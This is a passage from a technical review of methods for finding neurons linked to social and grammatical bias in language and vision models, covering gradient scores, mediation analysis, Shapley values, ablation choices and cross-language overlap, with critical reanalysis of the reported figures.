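| None | 25.26 | 91.42 | 22.47 |
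| Gap method of Liu and colleagues | 14.64 | 0.25 | 2.28 |
| Forward | 5.06 | 18.68 | 17.93 |
| Backward | 1.02 | 3.04 | 12.38 |
| Random numbers, forward settings | 25.65 | 53.59 | 33.28 |
| Random numbers, backward settings | 19.70 | 56.57 | 23.84 |

The new methods did better than the gap method on Llama-3.1 but worse on Mistral. On Llama-3.2, the gap method almost eliminated the difference, but the model chose something other than the two pronouns in 13.39% of cases, which suggests damage. Overwriting randomly selected numbers in Llama-3.2 removed about two fifths of the difference, although Lin and colleagues write that random selection did not reduce bias at all. The targeted methods removed much more, so their scores add information.

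On StereoSet, the forward method lowered Llama-3.1's stereotype score for gender from 77.34 to 68.75, while the gap method left it unchanged. The percentages are consistent with 128 test items, in which case the improvement is 11 answers. For each type of bias, Lin and colleagues chose the share of numbers to overwrite and the constant from 20 combinations. They report using half the data for choosing and half for testing, except for religion, which had too few items. But the scores they report for the chosen combinations in the search are the same as their final results. If both sets of scores come from the same half, the final results are too favourable.

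To support their objection about early layers, they computed the same scores for the first layer's hidden state. For gender in Llama-3.1, the average forward score there was about 17,000 times smaller than in the last layer. Overwriting first-layer numbers lowered the stereotype score only to 75.59. For nationality in Llama-3.2, however, the backward method worked better in the first layer (57.36) than in the last (62.93).

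A low score in an early layer may be correct, since a neuron that contributes little to the output should score low. But an average can hide exceptions, such as the two general neurons in layer 2 of Llama-7B that nearly wiped out the model's arithmetic. Scores computed in the last layer identify where bias can be reduced just before the output, but not which earlier neurons produced it.

### Strengthening neurons instead of silencing them

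Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, observe that a model can give stereotyped answers and still classify a stereotype correctly when asked about it. They therefore look for neurons that support correct answers about bias, rather than neurons that widen a gap. Their method, KnowBias, uses three types of yes-or-no question. One asks whether race influences problem-solving skills (no). Another asks whether it is a form of racial bias to believe that one race has better problem-solving skills (yes), and the third asks whether the model thinks such a belief is racial bias (yes).

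They use integrated gradients to attribute the probability of the expected answer to individual neurons. They keep neurons whose score exceeds a set fraction of the highest score in a large enough share of the questions. After combining the neurons for gender, race and religion, they multiply those neurons' activations by a constant whenever the model runs. They wrote 225 questions, but 45 were enough for nearly the full effect.

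| Llama-3.2-3B, gender | Ideal | Unmodified | KnowBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ score, ambiguous questions | 0 | −0.0066 | −0.0018 |
| BBQ score, questions with enough context | 0 | −0.6923 | −0.5499 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.7915 | 0.6674 |
| StereoSet ICAT, choosing a following sentence | 1 | 0.7000 | 0.8588 |

These benchmarks contain no questions about whether a belief is biased, so they test the neurons on material quite unlike the prompts used to select them. In that respect, they provide better evidence than a smaller gap on familiar templates. Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with seven other methods on three models, and it had the best average rank on each. Accuracy on four reasoning tests fell by at most 3.8 percentage points, and on Llama-3.2-3B it rose on three of the four. They also report that strengthening the same number of random neurons reduced bias much less. Not every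 result improved, however, and in Llama-3.1-8B the CrowS-Pairs score for religion moved further from 0.5, from 0.5733 to 0.6213.

The neurons are not specific to one attribute. Those selected with questions about race raised StereoSet's ICAT score for gender from 0.70 to 0.855, slightly more than those selected with questions about gender, which raised it to 0.84. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence of general knowledge about bias. But the neurons may only make the model spread its probability more evenly between plausible answers, which would improve scores whose ideal is an even split even if the neurons had nothing to do with fairness.

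An example from Pan and colleagues supports the more modest reading. In a StereoSet item about race, the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B gave a probability of 0.84 to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 0.11 to his looking for a car to steal. After they strengthened the neurons, the model gave each option a probability of 0.50. This made the model more than four times as likely to choose the theft, though Pan and colleagues present the result as successful debiasing.

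## Testing neurons by changing or removing them

Researchers can change a neuron's activation, run the network again and use the difference in the output as the neuron's score, instead of predicting its effect from gradients. The score shows that the neuron affects the output, but the size of the score depends on the new value they choose and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Giving "nurse" the activation of "man"

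Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, adapted mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. In an example by Judea Pearl, a drug affects recovery from a disease directly, but it also has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which affects recovery too. In a language model, a change of word in the text corresponds to the drug, a neuron to the aspirin, and the choice of pronoun to recovery.

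For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divide the probability of "he" by that of "she" and call the result y. A value below 1 is stereotypical. They then replace "nurse" with "man" and, in separate runs, change the sentence but not the neuron, or the neuron but not the sentence. These are invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Neuron's activation taken from | "he" | "she" | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
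| The nurse said that | "nurse" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The man said that | "man" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| The man said that | "nurse" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 9 |
| The nurse said that | "man" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Each effect is the proportional change from the first row:

total effect = 12 / 0.25 − 1 = 47
direct effect = 9 / 0.25 − 1 = 35
indirect effect = 0.5 / 0.25 − 1 = 1

The neuron's score is its indirect effect. Giving the neuron the activation it has for "man", while leaving "nurse" in the sentence, doubles the ratio of "he" to "she". The direct effect is the effect of changing the word while holding the neuron's activation fixed. In a nonlinear network the two effects need not add up to the total effect, and here their sum is well below it.

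A large total effect does not by itself show that a model is biased. If the invented model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", y would be 1 and the total effect would still be 12 / 1 − 1 = 11, because "man" ought to make "he" more likely. Likewise, a neuron with a high indirect effect may represent the meaning of "man" and have little to do with stereotypes about nurses.

### A few hundred numbers at one word

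Vig and colleagues applied this method to five sizes of GPT-2, using 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the main experiment, they replaced each profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "doctor" became "woman". They also measured total effects on WinoBias and Winogender, where the gender cue is a pronoun. For example, they replaced "she" with "he" in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model continues with "was caring" or "was screaming".

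| Total effect in GPT-2 | Professions | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 0.117 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Distilled | 130.9 | 0.118 | 0.081 |
| Small | 112.3 | 0.249 | 0.103 |
| Medium | 115.9 | 0.774 | 0.322 |
| Large | 96.9 | 0.751 | 0.364 |
| XL | 225.2 | 1.049 | 0.342 |

The untrained network shows almost no effect, so the sensitivity to gender comes from training. On the two pronoun datasets, the effect mostly grows with the size of the model. On professions it follows no steady trend, although the largest model has by far the largest effect. The averages for professions are so high partly because they are averages of ratios, which a few prompts with very large effects can raise sharply. If nine prompts have an effect of 10 and one has an effect of 1,000, the average is 109.

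The averages don't carry over to other experiments either. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, reused the method on GPT-2 small with four templates and report a total effect of 2.865, whereas Vig and colleagues had found 112. The effect fell to 1.858 after Jeoung and Diesner retrained the model with more dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But the model's CrowS-Pairs score rose slightly, from 56.87 to 57.63, so the bias had not decreased by that measure.

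Vig and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, use "neuron" to mean an individual number in the hidden state, not a feed-forward neuron. These experiments look at the hidden state at the token for the profession. GPT-2 small has 768 of these neurons in the embedding layer, which turns each token into numbers, and 768 in each of the 12 layers above it. About 4% of them, or some 400 out of 9,984, together had as large an effect as all of them. Most of those 400 were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

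That location partly follows from the method. Swapping every number in the embedding of "nurse" for those of "man" is the same as typing "man", so the embedding layer as a whole must produce the full total effect. In higher layers, attention has already copied information about the nurse to later words, and a swap at the profession can't change those copies. Jeoung and Diesner found that debiasing and further training changed the first two layers most, but they also intervened at the profession.

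The small share of numbers is more informative, though it doesn't show that the other 96% are irrelevant to gender. Vig and colleagues picked the numbers with the strongest individual effects in one direction. Some of the others may have the opposite effect and cancel out in the total. The selection also depends on the replacement word. When they replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", only about 30 of the top 100 numbers came from the embedding and first layers, and the rest were spread across most of the network.

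### Two filters that do the same job

Like a gap score computed for one neuron at a time, single ablation can miss neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier is right 50% of the time without filters A and B, and 90% of the time with either or both:

| Filters working | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Only A | 90% |
| Only B | 90% |
| Both | 90% |

Single ablation scores both filters at 0, although removing both costs 40 points.

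Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, took a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a reward among the players who earned it. They average a filter's contribution over all the subsets S of the other filters that might be working:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of filters, V is the measure of performance, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. In the example, A adds 40 points when B is missing and 0 when B is present, so its value is 20. B's value is also 20, and the two values add up to the full 40 points.

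Because the Shapley value is an average, it can also miss an effect that ablation would find. Suppose accuracy is 70% with neither filter, 60% with A alone, 70% with B alone and 80% with both. A lowers accuracy by 10 points without B and raises it by 10 with B, so its Shapley value is 0. But removing A from the complete network would lower accuracy by 10 points. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) made the general point that a neuron with a value of 0 may still play a significant role.

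Thousands of filters have too many subsets to test, so Ghorbani and Zou remove filters in random orders and record the change in performance at each step. They stop once the network has nearly failed, and they use most of their computation on filters that might belong in the top 100. Removing about a fifth of the filters at random breaks their smaller network, so when a filter is removed before that point, its duplicate is usually still working. As a result, the estimates for duplicates are lower than the formula would give.

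The highest-scoring filters matter for accuracy. In Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters, removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters, or the 20 most active ones, made no significant difference.

### A gender classifier and Black women

To test fairness, Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, to classify the faces in CelebA as male or female. It classified 98.0% of the test photographs correctly. They then ran it on PPB, a set of photographs that represents Black women, Black men, white women and white men equally, and it classified only 54.7% of the Black women as women.

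They used the average accuracy across the four groups as V, calculated Shapley values on half of the photographs, and removed the filters with the most negative values. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9% and the average rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. They report a substantial improvement for white women and a slight loss on CelebA. They don't say how many filters they removed, only that it was many fewer than the 105 removed with neuron conductance, a gradient method.

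The paper also doesn't give figures for men in its text, but we can infer their combined change from the averages. If the four groups count equally, a rise of 6.8 points in the average is a rise of 27.2 points in the sum. Black women gained exactly 27.2 points, so the average for the other three groups must have stayed at 95.0%. Since white women gained, the two groups of men together must have lost about as much.

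The repaired network may simply classify more faces as female, which would make it more accurate for women of both races and less accurate for men. A researcher could produce a similar shift without removing any filters, by lowering the probability required to classify a face as female. Comparing the two repairs would show whether the filters had a more specific role.

A negative value means that a filter lowers the average accuracy across the groups, not that it encodes race or gender. A filter that reacts to short hair could make the network mistake many Black women for men while being just as active for white people with short hair. Another filter could separate Black from white faces perfectly and have a value of 0 because later layers ignore it. The NeurIPS reviewer also asked whether the photographs that activate the "unfair" filters reveal what those filters capture. Without that information,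 we know that removing the filters helped on this test, but we don't know why.

Such scores also depend on how much redundancy the network has. When Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages filters to have overlapping functions, the Shapley values moved closer to zero, and the network kept working after they removed almost half of its lowest-valued filters. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still destroyed its accuracy.

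### Units for French grammatical gender

In some networks, a single unit does encode a property. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, looked for units that track whether a French noun is masculine or feminine. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a fixed number of memory values from each word to the next. They trained eight versions of a 1,300-unit LSTM on French Wikipedia, each from a different random starting point.

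In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), the adjective must agree with the feminine "robe", not the nearer, masculine "sac". Sukumaran and colleagues removed each unit in turn and checked whether the model still preferred "bleue" to "bleu". They found one to five units in each version of the model whose removal seriously disrupted agreement, by more than 40% in some sentences with an interfering noun. In one version, removing a critical unit reduced accuracy on long-distance agreement almost to chance.

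They also recorded the activity of these units and found that the gender units became active at the noun and often held their state until the word that had to agree with it. This supports the ablation results because it shows that the units carry gender information when agreement requires it. A third unit in the same version tracked sentence structure instead of gender. Removing it also disrupted agreement, so ablation alone would not have distinguished it from a gender unit.

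Grammatical gender is easier to trace to individual neurons than social bias is. Every French noun has a fixed gender, which usually can't be inferred from its meaning, so each sentence has one right answer. Training also rewards the model for retaining the noun's gender until a later word has to agree with it. A stereotype about nurses has no correct value, varies in strength with context, and can draw on any word associated with women in the training text. The LSTM also has to pass all its information through 1,300 units, while a transformer can access the noun directly through many attention heads. Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether transformers contain similar units.

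Even here, the removal impaired agreement with feminine nouns but left masculine agreement largely intact, so it did not produce a neutral model. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the masculine is a default stored across the network's weights, while the feminine needs an explicit signal, so removing that signal leaves only the default. Something similar may explain why GPT-2 large classified nearly everyone as a woman after Kavuri and colleagues zeroed its male neurons.

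### Zero, the mean or a swap

To ablate a neuron, researchers replace its activation with another value. Zero is the most common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero a neutral state. Other researchers use the neuron's mean activation over many inputs, as Ghorbani and Zou did, although they called it zeroing. Vig and colleagues used a counterfactual swap, which takes the activation from a matched input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

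*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a component's output into its mean and a part that varies with the input. Replacing the output with the mean removes only the variation, while zeroing it removes both parts. A large effect from zeroing therefore shows that the model depends on the component, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the property under study.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 for "nurse" and 4.8 for "man", with a mean of 5.0. Replacing the "nurse" activation with the mean changes it by 0.2, and replacing it with the "man" activation changes it by 0.4. Setting it to zero changes it by 5.2, thirteen times the difference between the two words.

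Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three interventions on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the neuron's new value, m is the midpoint between its activations for the two matched inputs, and Δ is the activation for the other input minus the activation for this one. The dose λ is 1 if the neuron is left alone, 0 at the midpoint and −1 after a complete swap. The example neuron has these doses:

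| New value | Dose for "nurse" | Dose for "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Mean (5.0) | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −25 | 25 |

Zeroing gives the neuron the same activation for both words, so it can no longer distinguish them. But "man" has the lower activation, and zero is far below it, further toward the male side. If later layers respond in proportion, they receive a much stronger signal for "male" than any they receive in ordinary text. The same ablation reverses the neuron's contribution for "nurse" and exaggerates it for "man". The size of these changes would differ for another pair of words.

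Zeroing a neuron that is normally close to 5 pushes the network outside its normal range. The later layers learned their weights with this neuron near 5, so a mistake after zeroing may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from a lack of information about gender. Replacing the activation with its mean can cause the same problem. If a neuron is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its mean is 5, a value it never takes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes a milder intervention, zeroing a neuron only when its activation falls within a narrow range linked to the concept.

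Changing a neuron's activation and removing the neuron can have very different effects. Zeroing two of Yu and Ananiadou's general neurons ruined Llama-7B's arithmetic, but swapping their start-token activations between "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a" would change nothing, because those activations are identical. In M-BERT, by contrast, Antverg and Belinkov could switch the gender of words by shifting the activations of 50 neurons, but never by zeroing them.

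In other experiments, the choice between zeroing and mean replacement makes little difference for some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares the two methods on units for grammar. The resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose mean activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero. Results from zeroing units in GPT-2, such as those of Kavuri and colleagues, therefore especially need to be checked with mean replacement. In the same experiment, mean replacement lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average for the chosen units, but also by 5.82% for random units used as a control.

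*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests all three interventions on the top 0.1% of neurons for each of four domains in Qwen2.5-32B. With every method, removing a domain's neurons hurt performance on its tasks more than removing other domains' neurons did. A poor choice of replacement value is more likely to distort a single neuron's score on a small output gap than a broad comparison like this one.

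A swap has the advantage of using activations that occur in real text, but how to interpret the result depends on the pair of words. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender and removes the profession. "Female nurse" and "male nurse" would differ only in gender, but that pair wouldn't test the stereotype attached to the word "nurse" on its own.

### When other parts compensate

The rest of the network reacts to the change, whatever the new value is. In the best-known case, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help to produce "Mary" after the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups at once does 1.9 times as much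 damage as the separate removals added together.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backup neurons are undetectable while the network is intact. For example, a main neuron might have an activation of 1 and its backup an activation of max(0, 0.5 − main), with the output being the sum of the two. The backup's activation and gradient are then both 0, and removing it changes nothing, just as with a neuron that has no function. If the main neuron is removed, the backup's activation rises to 0.5 and supplies all the remaining output.

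Their score therefore measures how much a component's ablation effect grows after the main components have been removed. It separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. Researchers must already know the main components to use this method.

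Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later neurons always oppose the signal from an earlier one, rather than lying dormant as backups. Suppose the main neuron contributes 1 and a later neuron responds with −0.4 times that amount, for an output of 0.6. Removing the main neuron also removes the opposition, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. This smaller drop looks like self-repair, although no neuron has switched on to compensate.

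Intermediate doses can tell the two accounts apart. If the main neuron's activation drops from 1 to 0.5, the dormant backup is still at 0, while the opposing neuron has already weakened from −0.4 to −0.2. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal. They fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later unit:

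contribution = own + γλ

Units with a negative slope γ are counterweights, which oppose the main neuron, while those with a positive slope are relays, which pass its signal on. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen units whose weights favour or suppress words about truth, so these proportions don't describe neurons in general.

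On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. That is good evidence against a simple switch for those heads, but both mechanisms may exist side by side. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads, one at a time, from the small language model Pythia-410M. Backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads that normally suppress copied words lost almost all of their strength.

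These experiments affect how to interpret a failed ablation, although none of them concerned social bias. Martra and colleagues found that zeroing their top religion neuron barely changed Llama's BBQ score, and suggested that the rest of the circuit had compensated. They could test this by zeroing the neuron while holding suspected backups at their original activations, as Gong and colleagues did with the heads in GPT-2. If the score then changed, the backups had been compensating for the loss of the neuron.

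## Whether different methods, languages and tasks point to the same neurons

If particular neurons cause a model's social bias, different ways of scoring neurons should identify many of the same ones. Neurons chosen with English sentences should also matter in Chinese, and neurons chosen with questions about buying a bicycle should also matter for advice about medical fees. Gamboa and colleagues compared methods, languages and kinds of bias, and *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks.

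### Two methods in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias: gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. They chose neurons using 4,289 sentence pairs from versions of CrowS-Pairs in the four languages.

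One study compared the entropy score, which picks neurons that are active mainly on one kind of biased text, with the gap method of Liu and colleagues, which attributes the difference in probability between two group words to neurons. The study also improved the gap method by replacing the absolute difference with a signed one, the probability of the more stereotyped word minus that of the less stereotyped one. A neuron with a high score therefore pushes the answer towards the stereotype.

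The whole search in Llama took 8.78 hours on one graphics processor. Scaling the neurons one at a time would have taken far longer, so a neuron's score may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

Gamboa and colleagues zeroed the selected neurons and measured bias on ambiguous BBQ questions in the four languages.

| BBQ bias score | Llama | Gemma | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
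| Neurons chosen by entropy | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Neurons chosen by the gap | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The entropy neurons had less effect than the gap neurons, even though there were more of them. The gap method selected 500 neurons, while the entropy method selected an average of 747 for each kind of bias in Llama and 1,691 in Gemma. In German, zeroing the entropy neurons raised the bias score from 0.21 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.55 to 0.60 in Olmo. Zeroing the gap neurons lowered the score in every model and language, but by very different amounts. Llama's score in Filipino fell from 0.34 to 0.00, while Olmo's score in German fell only from 0.55 to 0.52.

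The scores cover only the 150 stereotypes on which each unmodified model was most biased, and the strongest stereotypes count most. Gamboa and colleagues reasonably chose these to study biases that the models really have. But because the scores start from each model's strongest biases, any change that reshuffled a model's preferences would probably lower its score, even if the model was just as biased overall.

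### How much of the drop could be damage

Zeroing the gap neurons also made the models worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Llama's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. This matters for the bias result because a damaged model can look fair. For ambiguous questions, the BBQ formula simplifies to

s = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

A model that guesses at random gives both kinds of answer equally often and scores 0. A model that always picks the first option also scores 0 if the order of the options varies.

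Suppose zeroing turns the same share of a model's answers into guesses on both tests. Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, so Llama's margin over guessing fell from 28.5 points to 18.2, as we would expect if 36% of its answers had become guesses. By this rough estimate, the same share of guesses on BBQ would lower the bias score from 0.47 to 0.30.

| | Llama | Gemma | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
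| Accuracy before zeroing | 53.5% | 57.1% | 41.0% |
| Accuracy after zeroing | 43.2% | 52.7% | 39.5% |
| Estimated share of guesses | 36% | 14% | 9% |
| Bias score expected from guessing alone | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Measured bias score | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

By this estimate, damage explains about two fifths of the drop in Llama and Olmo and nearly two thirds in Gemma. The true shares could be quite different, because damage may affect answers to BBQ questions more or less than answers to exam questions. It would help to know how often the altered models chose "unknown", because a model with less bias should choose it more often, while a guessing model would choose it a third of the time. Gamboa and colleagues report only the combined score.

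They also report no test with random neurons. The entropy neurons are a partial substitute, since they show that zeroing several hundred neurons doesn't always reduce bias this much. But the gap method selects neurons that strongly influence the output, and zeroing any equally influential set might do similar damage. A fairer control would use the gap method on two harmless words, such as "tea" and "coffee", and zero the 500 neurons with the highest scores.

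### Overlap compared with chance

Gamboa and colleagues repeated the gap method separately for each language and each kind of bias, selecting 500 neurons each time, and counted how many neurons the sets shared. Llama has roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Two random sets of 500 would share an average of

500 × 500 / 459,000 ≈ 0.5 neurons

or 0.1% of each set. The chance level is about 0.14% in Gemma and Olmo, which have fewer neurons.

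| Pair of sets | Overlap | Shared neurons | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Filipino, Olmo (lowest for languages) | 6.6% | 33 | about 50 |
| Chinese and English, Llama (highest for languages) | 30.6% | 153 | about 280 |
| Lowest for kinds of bias, in Llama | 11.4% | 57 | about 100 |
| Highest for kinds of bias, in Gemma | 80.8% | 404 | about 560 |

Even the lowest overlap is far above chance. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because most of Llama's gap neurons lie in its last two layers. But two random sets of 500 neurons from those layers would share 1.7%, which is still much less than the measured values.

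Martra and colleagues raise the same concern about Salamandra-2B, where 85% to 98% of the top 0.1% of neurons for each category lie in the last layer, and they call the resulting overlap an artefact. But two random sets of 131 neurons from that layer's 5,440 would share only about three, a Jaccard index (shared neurons divided by neurons in either set) of 0.01. The measured values were between 0.34 and 0.55, so the concentration in one layer explains very little of the overlap.

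Overlap above chance doesn't prove that the shared neurons represent bias. A neuron that strongly affects the output could score high for almost any pair of words, including "tea" and "coffee". There is also no upper limit to compare the overlap with. If the sets of neurons found using two halves of the English sentences overlapped by only 40%, an overlap of 30.6% between English and Chinese would be close to the most one could expect.

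Gamboa and colleagues found that English and Chinese share more neurons than language pairs that include Filipino, and suggest that models encode bias differently in languages with little training data. However, their Filipino sentences cover only gender and sexual orientation, while the sentences in the other languages cover all seven kinds of bias. This difference alone could produce the low overlap. Using only sentences about gender and sexual orientation in every language would separate the two explanations.

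They also propose that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent other biases, because neurons for these three often have the highest average overlap with the rest. But the pattern varies a lot between models. The category with the highest average is social class in Llama (38.8%) and religion in Olmo (48.6%). In Gemma, gender has the lowest average of all seven categories (36.5%). Martra and colleagues likewise found that gender shared the fewest neurons with other categories in the Llama 3.2 models, which makes a central role for gender doubtful. Disability had the lowest average in Llama (14.2%), possibly because it had the fewest sentence pairs (184), which probably makes its ranking of neurons the noisiest.

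Martra and colleagues also found partial agreement between languages, using a score that ignores the output. For the top 1% of neurons in the two Llama models, the Jaccard index for English and Spanish was 0.13 to 0.20. When two sets are the same size, an index of J means that each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its neurons with the other, so these sets shared 23% to 33%, compared with 1% by chance. By the same formula, sets with an index of 0.32 share nearly half their neurons, which weakens the paper's claim that kinds of bias have mostly separate neurons, because it takes that index to mean that about two thirds of each set is unique.

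### The first layers or the last

Gamboa and colleagues don't say how many neurons the entropy and gap methods have in common, but different methods can find neurons in very different layers of the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the gap neurons lie in the last two of 32 layers. When You and colleagues looked for feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in that model, they found a peak in the first three layers. The first six layers contained 47.3% of their neurons, compared with the 19% expected from an even spread. In Qwen2.5, the first six layers contained 78.4%.

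Results from other studies fall in between. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) lists the 200 feed-forward features in GPT-2 with the highest "contrastive ratio". Of these, 33 are in layer 4 (counting from 0) and 8 are in layer 0. An even spread over the 12 layers would put about 17 in each. Ma and colleagues found a slight increase towards the middle and later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

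Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each score treats large activations. Take an early neuron and a late one with these invented activations:

| | Mean, feminine text | Mean, other text | Standard deviation | Raw difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early neuron | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Late neuron | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The late neuron's raw difference is ten times as large as the early neuron's, but the early neuron separates the two kinds of text much better. In the early layers, the hidden state is still close to the individual word, so a neuron there can react very consistently to "she". Martra and colleagues use raw differences, which favour the late neuron, whereas You and colleagues require a large standardised difference, which favours the early one.

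Martra and colleagues also show that the measurement point strongly affects where the largest differences appear, even with the same models and prompts. When they measured either of the two factors that make up a neuron's output, the 50 neurons with the largest differences came from 12 to 22 different layers, and the differences often peaked in the middle of the network. When they measured the product, the last layer had the highest average difference in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. In the smallest Llama model, that layer contained between 54% and 80% of the top 200 neurons.

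They conclude that multiplying the two factors concentrates the bias signal in the last layer. A simpler explanation may be that the products are larger there for every kind of text, which would make the raw differences larger too. Dividing each difference by the neuron's ordinary variation would test this.

Another reason the gap method favours late neurons is that it measures influence on the output, and the last layers act almost directly on the word probabilities. The prompts probably reinforce this, because Gamboa and colleagues leave a blank where "women" or "men" would be, so an early neuron that detects "women" has nothing to respond to. The sentences in the larger dataset from You and colleagues do contain such words.

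You and colleagues also found a different distribution across layers when they changed the dataset. On their smaller dataset, 41.1% of the neurons selected in Llama were in the first six layers and 42.5% were in the last six. The method selected very few neurons on this dataset (the percentages are consistent with a total of 73), so a few dozen neurons are enough to create a second peak.

You et al. argue that the early layers are the right place to intervene, because two rival methods chose neurons in later layers, and those neurons were worse at steering the model's wording. But their own steering effects were mostly tiny, and their figures for one rival method can't be correct. That method takes the same number of neurons from every layer, so Llama's first six layers should contain 19% of the chosen neurons, not the reported 33.3%.

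Neurons in early and late layers may both contribute, at different stages, as they did when Yu and Ananiadou traced how Llama-7B gets from "nurse" to "woman". To compare the stages fairly, researchers could score every neuron on the same sentences, zero the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, and compare the effect with that of zeroing random neurons from the same layer.

Making a model less biased may or may not move its bias neurons to different layers. Liu and colleagues suggested that FairBERTa is less biased than RoBERTa because many of its bias neurons had moved to the first layers. Gamboa and colleagues followed Olmo through eight stages of its training to follow instructions and found that the distribution of bias neurons across layers hardly changed.

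### Price advice and the seller's name

Ma and colleagues tested whether neurons chosen for one task can be used to reduce bias in another. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct advise a buyer on an opening offer for an item such as a bicycle or a piano, and changed only the seller's name. They used 64 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people, such as Jamal Washington and Hunter Becker, and collected 100 answers for each prompt. The model suggested lower offers when the seller's name was associated with Black people.

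To combine products with very different prices, they used the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean offer for Black names − mean offer for white names) / pooled standard deviation

If the offers for Black names are $59 lower on average and the standard deviation is $100, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is −0.59. The unmodified model also had an average SMD of −0.59 across the 10 of 30 products with the largest differences.

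Ma and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the weights that carry it forward and adding up the results over the prompt. They average this score separately over the Black names and the white names, which gives two rankings. From the top neurons for Black names, they exclude any that are also at the top for white names, and they zero the rest. For example, if the top four for Black names are A, B, C and D, and the top three for white names are A, B and E, they zero C and D. They apply this rule to units in the attention and feed-forward blocks, though most of the selected units are in the feed-forward blocks. They also tried removing whole attention heads.

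| Where the selected units came from | SMD after zeroing neurons | SMD after removing attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Prompts about the nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The bias fell less when the selection prompts differed more from the test prompts. Ma and colleagues conclude that no universal bias neuron exists, and that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to the context.

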